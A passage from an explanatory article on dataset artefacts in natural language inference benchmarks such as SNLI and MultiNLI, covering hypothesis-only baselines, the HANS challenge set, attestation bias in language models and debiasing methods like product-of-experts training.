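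A classifier can do well on FN+ by noticing bad grammar. A program made the dataset's hypotheses by replacing a word in the premise, and bad replacements often produced nonsense like "That is the way the system creations," which the premise does not entail. Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses that the classifier had correctly labelled as entailed and found that 88% were grammatical, compared with only 20% of 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

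SICK is the most useful comparison for SNLI because both describe everyday scenes and draw on the same photo captions. Tsuchiya's classifier scored 56.7% on SICK, exactly the majority baseline. He suggests that SNLI's clues may come from having people compose the hypotheses, whereas SICK's makers derived their sentences by rule. He is probably right, but the comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the classifier also had far less to learn from in SICK, which has 4,500 training pairs to SNLI's 549,367. It answered "neutral" for all but 8 of SICK's 4,927 test pairs. SICK isn't free of clues either, since Gururangan and colleagues cite work from 2014 in which features such as negation strongly predicted its labels.

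### How the clues got into SNLI

Gururangan and colleagues think that workers used a few simple strategies to write hypotheses quickly. For one SNLI premise, a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on the dock, which drops most of the detail. The neutral one adds a motive, that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family. The contradiction is that she is not taking money for any of her sticks. Each strategy tends to leave certain words behind:

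| Label | Quick way to write the hypothesis | Typical words | Matching part of SNLI's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Use a more general word or a vaguer number | animal, instrument, outdoors, least | "There are animals outdoors" |
| Neutral | Add a purpose, a cause or a plausible detail | because, tall, sad, favorite | "to catch a stick" |
| Contradiction | Deny the scene or substitute another activity | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | "sitting on a couch" |

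Some of these words depend on the photographs. Most captions describe people doing something, so a worker could contradict nearly any of them by writing that the people were asleep. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the many cats in contradictions to the many dogs in the photos.

The last column of the table comes from the example about two dogs that every worker saw. Gururangan and colleagues think this example probably primed the workers to write "animal" for "dog" and "outdoors" for a particular place. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving other workers a different example. "Animal" and "outdoors" are also natural generalisations for photos of dogs in fields, so workers might have chosen them without the example.

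The strategies also affect length, because adding a purpose makes a sentence longer and removing detail makes it shorter. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. Length is a weaker clue in MultiNLI, possibly because its premises are more varied.

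Longer phrases can predict the label even more reliably than single words. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched the training data for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed between them. In SNLI, 99.7% of the hypotheses containing "tall human" are neutral, and 93.5% of those containing "at home" are contradictions. In MultiNLI, 92.4% of those containing "There are no" are contradictions. A classifier that used only such patterns scored 64.4% on SNLI and 52.9% on MultiNLI, close to fastText's scores.

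Contradictions use "not" and "nobody" much more often than the other hypotheses do, so a system can learn to predict the label from those words instead of from the relation between premise and hypothesis. This doesn't make the labels wrong. If a woman is selling bamboo sticks, it is a contradiction to say that she isn't taking money for any of them.

### How much is a single clue worth?

The simplest measure of a clue is the conditional probability of a label given a word, which is the share of hypotheses containing the word that have that label:

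p(label | word) = hypotheses with both the word and the label ÷ all hypotheses with the word

Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) ÷ ( p(word) × p(label) ) ] = log [ p(label | word) ÷ p(label) ]

PMI is zero if the word and the label are independent. If each label makes up a third of the data, a word that occurs with only one label has the highest possible PMI with that label, log 3 (about 1.10 using natural logarithms).

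Both measures ignore how common the word is. Liu and colleagues point out that a pattern that occurs only once always has a conditional probability of 1, because the single hypothesis containing it has some label. Such a pattern would look like a perfect clue but be useless on new pairs. To address this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the counts before calculating PMI, which pulls the values for rare words towards zero.

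Román Jaimes gives counts for several two-word phrases in SNLI's training data, and the table below uses them to calculate how useful each phrase is as a clue to contradiction. The last column shows how many more correct answers a program would get than by guessing at random if it answered "contradiction" whenever it found the phrase. The first row is an invented word that occurs once. The smoothed PMI assumes an extra 100 hypotheses for each label.

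| Word or phrase | Hypotheses containing it | Share that are contradictions | PMI | Smoothed PMI | Correct answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a word that occurs once | 1 | 100% | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.7 |
| nobody is | 1,784 | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | about 1,190 |
| is sleeping | 3,737 | 86% | 0.95 | 0.90 | about 1,970 |
| in the | 33,127 | 42% | 0.23 | 0.23 | about 2,870 |

For example, the program would label 86% of the 3,737 hypotheses containing "is sleeping" correctly, while random guessing would get a third of them right. The gain is therefore 3,737 × (0.86 − 1/3), or about 1,970 correct answers. "Nobody is" is more reliable but gains fewer correct answers because it is only half as common. "In the" gains the most, although a program that relied on it would be wrong more often than right.

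This complicates the choice of a measure. One standard option, local mutual information, multiplies PMI by the number of times the word and label occur together, and it ranks "in the" as the top clue to contradiction. Román Jaimes considers this phrase uninformative. He multiplies PMI by the logarithm of the count instead, which ranks "nobody is" first and moves up other negations such as "no one". This suits his purpose of finding phrases that needed balancing with new examples. It would be less useful for explaining why hypothesis-only classifiers do so well, since weak clues in very common phrases also add to the classifiers' scores.

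Even if the three real phrases never occurred together, they would add only about 6,000 correct answers among SNLI's 549,367 training pairs, or 1.1 percentage points. A classifier that scores 67% must therefore combine many clues. Gururangan and colleagues note that even the most predictive words are not very frequent, which suggests that the workers had many different habits. Deleting a short list of suspicious words from SNLI would leave most of the clues.

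### Do language models write better hypotheses?

Many researchers now have language models write their data because this is cheaper and faster than paying people. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, tested whether this removes the clues. They gave SNLI's instructions, with a small change to the output format, to three models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and the much smaller Mistral 7B. Each wrote hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training premises, producing 133,629 pairs.

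Proebsting and Poliak then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on each model's pairs and on a matching part of SNLI. They also read 300 pairs from each source to see whether they agreed with the labels. Their earlier paper on the experiment, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), lists the accuracy for each source:

| Writer of the hypotheses | Labels the researchers agreed with | Naive Bayes, hypothesis only | BERT, hypothesis only | BERT trained on SNLI's hypotheses |
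|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 92.7% | 64% | 72% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 80% | 86% | 65% |
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 85% | 91% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 92% | 96% | 88% |

The models' hypotheses were much easier to classify than the workers'. GPT-4's labels were the most accurate of the four and also the easiest to guess, so checking that labels are correct does not protect against artefacts. A classifier that had learned only the habits of SNLI's workers did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on the workers' own (last column), which suggests that GPT-4 used similar strategies more consistently.

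Using only the ten most informative words, Naive Bayes predicted the labels of each model's hypotheses with over 60% accuracy, but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI. When the premise was that two women were hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4's contradiction was that they were swimming in a pool. It used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of its total. Mistral wrote "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times.

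Some of the clues seem to come from the instructions. Their example of an entailed hypothesis begins with "There", and the capitalised word "There" occurs 16,707 times in Mistral's hypotheses, 99% of the time in entailments. "Catch" became a clue to neutral in Llama's data, and "couch" a clue to contradiction in Mistral's. Language models often copy features of the examples in their prompts, so this overlap is better evidence of priming than Gururangan and colleagues had for the workers.

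The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models. SNLI had about 2,500 writers with different habits, while each new dataset had in effect one. The workers could also remember what they had written and were warned not to reuse sentences. GPT-4 answered each request separately, so it couldn't avoid an idea it had already used thousands of times, such as people going to the pool. Proebsting and Poliak also used only one prompt, and a different one might have produced more variety. Still, many developers would use a model this way.

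Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to write pairs that require knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures. In a pilot with 2,400 pairs, certain words again gave away the labels. For instance, neutral hypotheses often contained "might", "may", "perhaps" or "likely". Mistral's hypotheses showed the same pattern, and 98% of those containing "may" were neutral. Chomphooyod and colleagues therefore banned such words from neutral hypotheses, forbade contradictions that simply added "not", and limited differences in length.

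Length was also a clue to the label in GPT-5.2's hypotheses, but the pattern was the opposite of SNLI's. Entailments were the longest and neutral hypotheses the shortest. Before filtering, a rule based only on length reached an F1 score of 51.0%. F1 falls both when a rule wrongly gives a label and when it fails to give it, and random guessing among three equally common labels would score about 33%. After filtering, the same rule scored 39.0% on the main part of the dataset.

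Chomphooyod and colleagues also hid the premises from two chat models based on Google's Gemma. The models' F1 scores fell to between 21% and 29%, which the researchers took as a sign that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts. This conclusion is too strong, because they apparently didn't train the models on the dataset's hypotheses, so the models couldn't learn its clues. A model that can't see the premise may also reasonably answer "neutral", and answering "neutral" every time would give an F1 of only 16.7% on balanced data, however many clues the hypotheses contained. The test is therefore not comparable with Proebsting and Poliak's, and it remains unclear how well a trained classifier could guess GPT-5.2's labels.

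### From the dataset to the systems trained on it

The hypothesis-only results show that a system can get many of SNLI's and MultiNLI's labels right without inferring anything from a premise. ESIM's 86.7% on SNLI is 52 points above the majority baseline but only about 15 points above BERT's hypothesis-only score. A score of 70% on SNLI is almost no evidence that a system can do inference. Poliak and colleagues recommend comparing every new NLI system with a version of itself that receives only the hypotheses.

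The results don't prove that a system given both sentences ignores the premise. A hypothesis-only classifier has to rely on clues in the hypothesis, but a system that also receives the premise "A man inspects the uniform" can use it to identify "The man is sleeping" as a contradiction. Román Jaimes argues that any part of a score between 33.3% and his baseline of 61.6% probably comes from spurious clues, but the baseline only shows how many answers could have come from them.

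Tsuchiya trained two neural networks on complete SNLI pairs, then tested them with every word of the premise replaced by a symbol for an unknown word. They still scored 54.1% and 48.6%, so they had learned some clues from the hypotheses. However, their training had included no blank premises, and they may have used the hypothesis differently when they had a real premise to compare it with.

Later researchers disagree about how much this matters. Srikanth and Rudinger argue in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) that models trained on both sentences learn to use the premise, even when the hypothesis contains a strong clue to a different label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets and concludes that such models may still rely on the hypothesis alone, depending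 on the task and the data. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) report that on their pairs of mathematical sentences, current language models are less prone to relying on the hypothesis alone than the previous generation.

A system can also use both sentences without doing any real inference. Gururangan and colleagues found that in 8.8% of SNLI's entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs. When every word matches in this way, the pair is an entailment about 96% of the time. A hypothesis-only baseline could not detect this shortcut, because checking for matching words requires reading the premise.

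## Do models that read both sentences still use shortcuts?

Hypothesis-only scores don't show whether models trained on complete pairs rely on the same clues. Researchers have tested this in several ways. Nearly all the models they used date from before 2025 and are now obsolete, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the tests still work on newer models.

### Easy and hard pairs

Gururangan and colleagues used their hypothesis-only classifier to split each test set in two. Pairs that it labelled correctly were "easy", and pairs that it got wrong were "hard". They then trained three of the best models of 2018 on complete pairs and compared their accuracy on the two groups:

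| Model | SNLI, all pairs | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, all pairs | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

Even DIIN, the strongest of the three, did about 21 points worse on the hard SNLI pairs. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts.

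That may be right, but the gap doesn't prove it, because hard pairs may be harder for other reasons. "The man is sleeping" is easy for a hypothesis-only classifier to label, but it is also easy for anyone who has read the premise, which says the man is inspecting a uniform. A hypothesis that makes a subtle point about the premise is likely to be hard to label with or without the premise.

Doubtful labels would also end up mostly among the hard pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of SNLI's test labels are wrong and that the hypothesis-only classifier matches only one in six of them. About 12.6% of the hard pairs would then have a wrong label, compared with 1.2% of the easy ones. A perfect reader who used no shortcuts would score about 99% on the easy pairs and 87% on the hard ones, a gap of more than 11 points. Testing people on both groups would show how much of the gap comes from the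 pairs themselves, but Gururangan and colleagues didn't do this.

Results on the hard pairs also provide some evidence in the models' favour. The hypothesis-only classifier scores 0% on these pairs by definition, and so would any model that used the same clues in the same way. DIIN got almost three-quarters of them right, so it must have learned something from the premises or found clues in the hypotheses that the simpler classifier missed.

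### The HANS challenge set

A more direct test is to write new pairs on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this for three shortcuts that compare the premise with the hypothesis. Their challenge set is called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It targets these rules:

| Shortcut | Answer "entailment" if... | A pair where this is right | A pair where this is wrong |
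|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | every word of the hypothesis is in the premise | The judge was paid by the actor. → The actor paid the judge. | The actor was paid by the judge. → The actor paid the judge. |
| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The actor and the professor shouted. → The professor shouted. | The managers near the scientist shouted. → The scientist shouted. |
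| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it. For example, "The actor slept" is a complete clause in its premise, so it is also an unbroken stretch of words from the premise, and all its words are in the premise.

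McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn these rules because they usually give the right label in MultiNLI. They found 2,419 training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and 2,158 of these (89%) were entailments. The other 261 are counterexamples, but in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these 133 by learning a separate rule about "not" and still predict entailment for other pairs with matching words.

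To build HANS, they wrote ten templates for each shortcut, five on which it works and five on which it fails. One template is "The [noun] near the [noun] [verb]", with the second noun and the verb as the hypothesis. A program filled each template with different words 1,000 times, which made 30,000 pairs in all. The researchers took several precautions so that a wrong answer would point to the shortcut:

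- They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any role. A model couldn't reject "The lawyer visited the doctors" as implausible, as it could reject "The book read the student".
- They used only verbs that MultiNLI's training set contains at least 50 times in each construction the test requires.
- They kept the three groups apart, so no pair for lexical overlap was also an example of the subsequence or constituent rule.

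HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it was often unclear whether a pair was neutral or a contradiction. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may have helped the judge too, but readers will probably assume not.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN uses each sentence's grammatical structure. The fourth model, BERT, had already learned from a large amount of unlabelled text.

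| Model | MultiNLI | Entailment: overlap | Entailment: subsequence | Entailment: constituent | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

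The models answered "entailment" almost every time. BERT got between 4% and 16% of the non-entailments right, while guessing would get about half right, so it was applying something close to the suspected rules. Averaging its six scores across the two halves hides this, because the result, 55%, looks like guessing.

BERT's few successes were uneven. It was right half of the time on sentences like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", which doesn't entail that the senators ran. But it scored 0% when the subject and object changed places, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Other researchers had found that BERT could match verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore think BERT had the necessary grammatical information but hadn't learned from MultiNLI how it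 mattered for inference.

HANS was also difficult for people. Workers on Mechanical Turk averaged 76%, even after the researchers excluded more than half of them for failing simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. Some of the sentences, such as "The senators paid in the office danced," can mislead even a careful reader. But the workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so they made a different kind of mistake from the models.

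These failures had almost no effect on MultiNLI scores. The 261 training pairs that contradict the overlap rule make up less than 0.07% of the training set. If the test set has a similar share, a model could get every such pair wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

### Added words and shuffled words

Naik and colleagues (2018) had already found signs of the overlap shortcut with a simpler method, one of their "stress tests" for NLI. According to McCoy and colleagues, Naik's team added "and true is true" to the end of MultiNLI hypotheses. This can't change the correct label, so a model that understands the sentences should ignore it, but it reduces the share of the hypothesis's words that match the premise.

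Sinha and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words of NLI pairs and found that models often gave the same labels as before. This is disturbing if the labels are supposed to depend on what the sentences mean, since "The actor paid the judge" and "The judge paid the actor" contain the same words.

The Decomposable Attention model can't distinguish those two sentences, yet it scored 72% on MultiNLI. A model can apparently label most of MultiNLI's pairs correctly without identifying who did what to whom.

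### Do models ignore the premise?

HANS shows that models can compare the two sentences badly, but not whether they rely on clues in the hypothesis and ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They compare a model to a student whose practice questions contain hints. A student who sees only part of each question has to use the hints, but one who sees the whole question may still learn to answer it properly.

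They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI and selected test pairs that probably contained clues, because either a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled them correctly. They then rewrote each premise by hand to change the correct label, without changing the hypothesis. In one original pair, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the new premise, the ox carries her across the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis. A model that relied on the hypothesis would still answer "contradiction".

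They edited 50 pairs for each possible change of label. A second researcher labelled the new pairs without seeing the intended answers and mostly agreed with them. RoBERTa's accuracy on the edited pairs was as follows:

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

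The average is about 73%. The word-counting model got only 16% of the same pairs right, even though its input included both sentences. RoBERTa did about as well on another 300 edited examples, where the task was to judge whether a new piece of information made a hypothesis more or less likely. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that models trained on data full of artefacts can still learn to use the premise.

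This is good evidence that RoBERTa usually did so, but the clues may still have influenced it. Its accuracy was 91% on the ordinary SNLI test set, and part of the drop from that level may have come from clues that now pointed to the wrong label. The paper describes accuracy on the edited pairs as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% for neutral pairs that became entailments. The 42% is based on only 50 pairs and could be off by about 14 points, but it would still be well below the others. Neutral hypotheses tend to add a motive or a detail, and RoBERTa may have learned to treat such additions as unsupported even when the new premise supports them.

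*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, by Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, uses a method that needs no rewriting. It takes a pair that a model has labelled as an entailment or a contradiction and replaces its premise with one from another pair chosen at random. The two sentences are now almost certainly unrelated, so the model should change its answer to neutral. The researchers define the model's attentiveness as the percentage of answers that change.

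When the premise was replaced with an unrelated one, models fine-tuned on the RTE data changed 97% to 100% of their answers, while those fine-tuned on MultiNLI changed only 47% to 82%. DeBERTa-large, which had 91% accuracy on MultiNLI, changed 69% of its entailment and contradiction answers.

The two studies tested different situations, which may explain why they seem to disagree. Srikanth and Rudinger's new premises were still about the girl and her ox, while a random premise might be about the settlement of the Ligurian coast. MultiNLI's workers wrote every hypothesis in response to its premise, so the dataset contains few unrelated pairs, and a model trained on it may not have learned how to handle them. Such a model could use the premise when it is relevant and otherwise rely on the hypothesis alone.

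They also used different datasets. Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI because random pairs of its captions too often seemed to describe the same person. In a sample of 50 random pairs, "neutral" was the right label for only 70%. High attentiveness also doesn't rule out other shortcuts. A model that relied on matching words would do very well on this test, because unrelated sentences share few words.

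OpenAI's GPT-3 became less attentive when its prompt included worked examples, even though its accuracy on the normal pairs went up. It changed 93% of its MultiNLI answers with no examples, 66% with one example of each label, and 62% with three of each. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 might have memorised MultiNLI's labels during training. That could explain good accuracy alongside low attentiveness, but not why attentiveness was high when the prompt contained no examples.

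### When the hypothesis is a known fact

Language models may also use a shortcut that doesn't depend on how workers write hypotheses. A model trained on much of the internet may answer "entailment" because the hypothesis appeared in some form in its training text, whether or not the premise supports it. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, call such a hypothesis attested and the shortcut *attestation bias*. They couldn't search the training text, so they asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and counted it as attested if the model answered "true".

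They adapted two of their examples from the business world to show when this shortcut works:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Does the premise entail it? | Answer from memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google bought YouTube. | Google owns YouTube. | yes | yes |
| Google owns YouTube. | Google bought YouTube. | no | yes |
| Apple bought Samsung. | Apple owns Samsung. | yes | no |
| Apple owns Samsung. | Apple bought Samsung. | no | no |

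Relying on memory gives the right answer in the first and last rows. In the second, the hypothesis is true but doesn't follow from the premise, since Google could own YouTube by having created it. In the third, the hypothesis is false but follows from the premise.

The main experiment used Levy/Holt, a dataset of short sentences that each relate two things. McKenna and colleagues replaced the relation in each premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the replacement premise, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not entail it. They showed each of three models four worked examples with explanations before testing it. GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others. Such errors were 1.9 times as likely for attested hypotheses with Meta's LLaMA-65B and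 twice as likely with Google's PaLM.

A few of these answers were correct. The researchers checked the random premises and found that 9.6% entailed the hypothesis. These cases could explain the whole difference only if most of them involved attested hypotheses.

A second experiment avoided this problem by keeping the inference the same and changing the names. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", just as "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith apples" entails "Helsinki exports Granny Smith apples". But GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones. Common names may have lowered the score most because the model's training data contained so many other statements about them.

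When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to treat the statements as hypothetical and ignore whether they were true, its error rates fell only slightly, to 39.0% for attested hypotheses and 17.6% for the others. The rate for attested hypotheses was still more than twice as high. This is evidence against the defence that the models were using a looser definition of entailment, such as RTE's. That definition asks what a reader would infer is most likely true, and a reader who already knows that a hypothesis is true will think it likely.

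This is a problem for the argument from common sense, which treats background knowledge as a strength of the test. A reader who knows that Paris is in France can infer "There are Algerians in France" from "There are Algerians in Paris". A model that remembers that there are Algerians in France gives the same answer without needing the premise. Both have relevant knowledge, but only the reader has made an inference, and we can't tell from the label which one did.

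The shortcut can change scores a lot, though the size of the effect depends on the model and the data. McKenna and colleagues divided the Levy/Holt pairs by whether memory alone would give the right label. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when memory agreed with the label and 10.8 when it didn't, and PaLM scored 79.1 and 31.5. But on pairs from the first RTE challenge, PaLM's two scores were close, at 87.1 and 83.4.

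Attestation bias also matters outside benchmarks. An employee might give a chatbot the company's rulebook and ask whether unused holiday carries over to the next year. If the rulebook doesn't cover this, the chatbot should say so, but one with a strong attestation bias might answer "yes" because that is the usual rule elsewhere.

Psychologists have known for decades that people also tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions even when the logic is bad. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews several studies that found the same tendency in language models, including one in which models preferred plausible conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. Since people do this too, relying on belief instead of inference doesn't show that a system lacks understanding altogether. But a high score is weaker evidence of inference on any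 test where the entailed hypotheses are usually true, because a system can find many of the right answers through belief alone.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tries to use the bias instead of removing it. The system rewrites a premise as several similar statements that the model already classifies as true, tests whether the model accepts the matching conclusion for each, and combines the answers. If the model accepts most of these conclusions, the general pattern of inference is probably sound.

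### Training models to avoid shortcuts

If models learn shortcuts because they work on the training data, adding examples where the shortcuts fail should help. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to MultiNLI's training set. BERT and ESIM then scored about 100% on every part of HANS, and their MultiNLI scores rose by 0.3 points. Decomposable Attention still got only 26% of the overlap non-entailments right, because its architecture cannot represent word order.

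It is less clear what BERT had learned. When the researchers withheld some templates from the extra training data, BERT did well on some of them but failed completely on others. Before the extra training, it had correctly accepted that "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors." After training that included passive sentences only as non-entailments, its accuracy on pairs like this one was 0%. It seems to have replaced one bad rule with another, that passive premises never entail anything. On a separate set of short comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, training on the full set of extra examples raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailments from 28% to 73%. On longer comparisons, it rose only from 26% to 33%.

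Elazar and colleagues added pairs with random premises, labelled neutral, to MultiNLI's training data. The attentiveness of the language model T5-large rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 89.3%. Adding such pairs to GPT-3's prompt raised its attentiveness only from 66% to 77% and lowered its accuracy from 77% to 66%.

#### Product of experts

Another method leaves the training data alone and changes how much a model learns from each pair. In product-of-experts training, developers first train a hypothesis-only model, which learns the clues. They then train the main model on complete pairs, but calculate its errors from the two models' combined predictions:

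combined probability of a label = (main model's probability × hypothesis-only model's probability) ÷ (the sum of these products over all three labels)

Suppose that the hypothesis is "Nobody is sleeping" and the hypothesis-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other labels 0.05 each. The main model is undecided and gives each label 1/3. With the usual training method, the strength of the push towards the correct label is 1 minus the probability the model gives it. The table compares the push in ordinary training with the push when the combined probability takes the main model's place:

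| Premise | Correct label | Main model's probability | Push in ordinary training | Combined probability | Push in product-of-experts training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person is sleeping. | contradiction | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Everyone is awake. | entailment | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The main model learns little from pairs where the clue gives the right answer and a lot from pairs where the clue is misleading. For the combined prediction to favour entailment in the second row, the main model must assign entailment more than 18 times the probability it assigns contradiction, which it can do consistently only by using the premise. After training, the developers discard the hypothesis-only model and use the main model alone.

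The method can only remove clues that the hypothesis-only model has learned. It can also remove too much, because some clues occur alongside valid evidence. For example, "Nobody is sleeping" contradicts "A person is sleeping", and a model should learn that.

In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (April 2026), Mathew tests this method on SNLI with ELECTRA-Small, a model with 14 million parameters. Mathew credits the method to Clark and colleagues (2019), who reported substantial improvements on challenge sets. In Mathew's test, accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, or about 20 of the 9,824 test pairs. The main model's agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. Mathew interprets this drop as less reliance on artefacts.

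Despite its title, the paper doesn't multiply the two models' probabilities. It gives each training pair a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (hypothesis-only model's highest probability)^1.5

(The full formula adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, then divides by the average weight.) The weight depends on how confident the hypothesis-only model is, but not on whether its prediction is correct. Both pairs in the table above would therefore get the same low weight, even though the one about everyone being awake is more useful for unlearning the clue.

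The reported numbers also don't fit together. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. At 57.7%, both models would be right on at least 57.7 + 89.1 − 100 = 46.8% of the pairs, so they couldn't agree on only 45.0%. The lower figure is possible, but it would mean the model hadn't learned many of the clues that fastText learned in 2018. The formula also can't produce both of the example weights, 0.3 and 2.8. With three labels, the highest probability is between 1/3 and 1, so no weight can be more than about 5.2 times another, and 2.8 is over nine times 0.3.

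If the 45.8% figure is correct, the fall in agreement is still a good sign, because a perfect model would agree with such a classifier on 45.8% of the pairs. But the fall is weak evidence that the method works, and the paper reports that the trained model still had trouble with negation and numbers.

#### Training against one shortcut and strengthening another

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, tried to train attestation bias out of newer models, including Llama 3, Mistral 7B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. They fine-tuned the models on valid inferences about things that aren't true, so that remembering facts wouldn't help. The training improved the models' inference and reduced hallucinations, meaning cases where a model accepts a conclusion that the premise doesn't support.

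In a follow-up study, *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) examined a shortcut based on word frequency. General words tend to be more common than specific ones, and entailments often go from specific to general. For example, "X whispers to Y" entails "X talks to Y", and "talk" is more common than "whisper". A model could therefore do fairly well by answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has the more common verb.

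They divided Levy/Holt into pairs where this rule gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one, then tested four models before and after fine-tuning on the same kind of untrue statements. The scores measure how well a model's confidence separates entailments from other pairs, with 100 as the maximum:

| Model | Rule right, before | Rule wrong, before | Rule right, after | Rule wrong, after |
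|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

The training greatly improved the three smaller models on pairs where the rule works, but improved them little or not at all on pairs where it fails. The gap between the two groups widened for all four models. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models had come to rely more on word frequency. As with the easy and hard pairs, other differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. But the pairs stayed the same before and after training, so a difference in difficulty alone wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew.

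These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the strongest current systems may behave differently. The result still shows why researchers should test a remedy for side effects. The fine-tuning reduced hallucinations and raised the models' scores on most pairs, but it also made them rely more on word frequency, which the researchers discovered only because they tested for it separately.

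## Can a benchmark be built without shortcuts?

Better training can make one model less dependent on shortcuts, but other models can still use them to score well on the benchmark. Researchers have therefore also tried to fix the data by deleting easy pairs, collecting pairs that fool existing models, balancing words across the labels, splitting the writing between people and language models, and building separate tests for different kinds of inference.

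### Deleting the easy pairs

If a hypothesis-only classifier can label a pair, the obvious remedy is to delete that pair. Gururangan and colleagues considered doing this to SNLI and MultiNLI, but thought it could create new artefacts. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 hypotheses contain the word "no" and that someone deletes all the contradictions among them:

| Hypotheses containing "no" | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment |
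|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 800 (80%) | 120 (12%) | 80 (8%) |
| After filtering | 0 | 120 (60%) | 80 (40%) |

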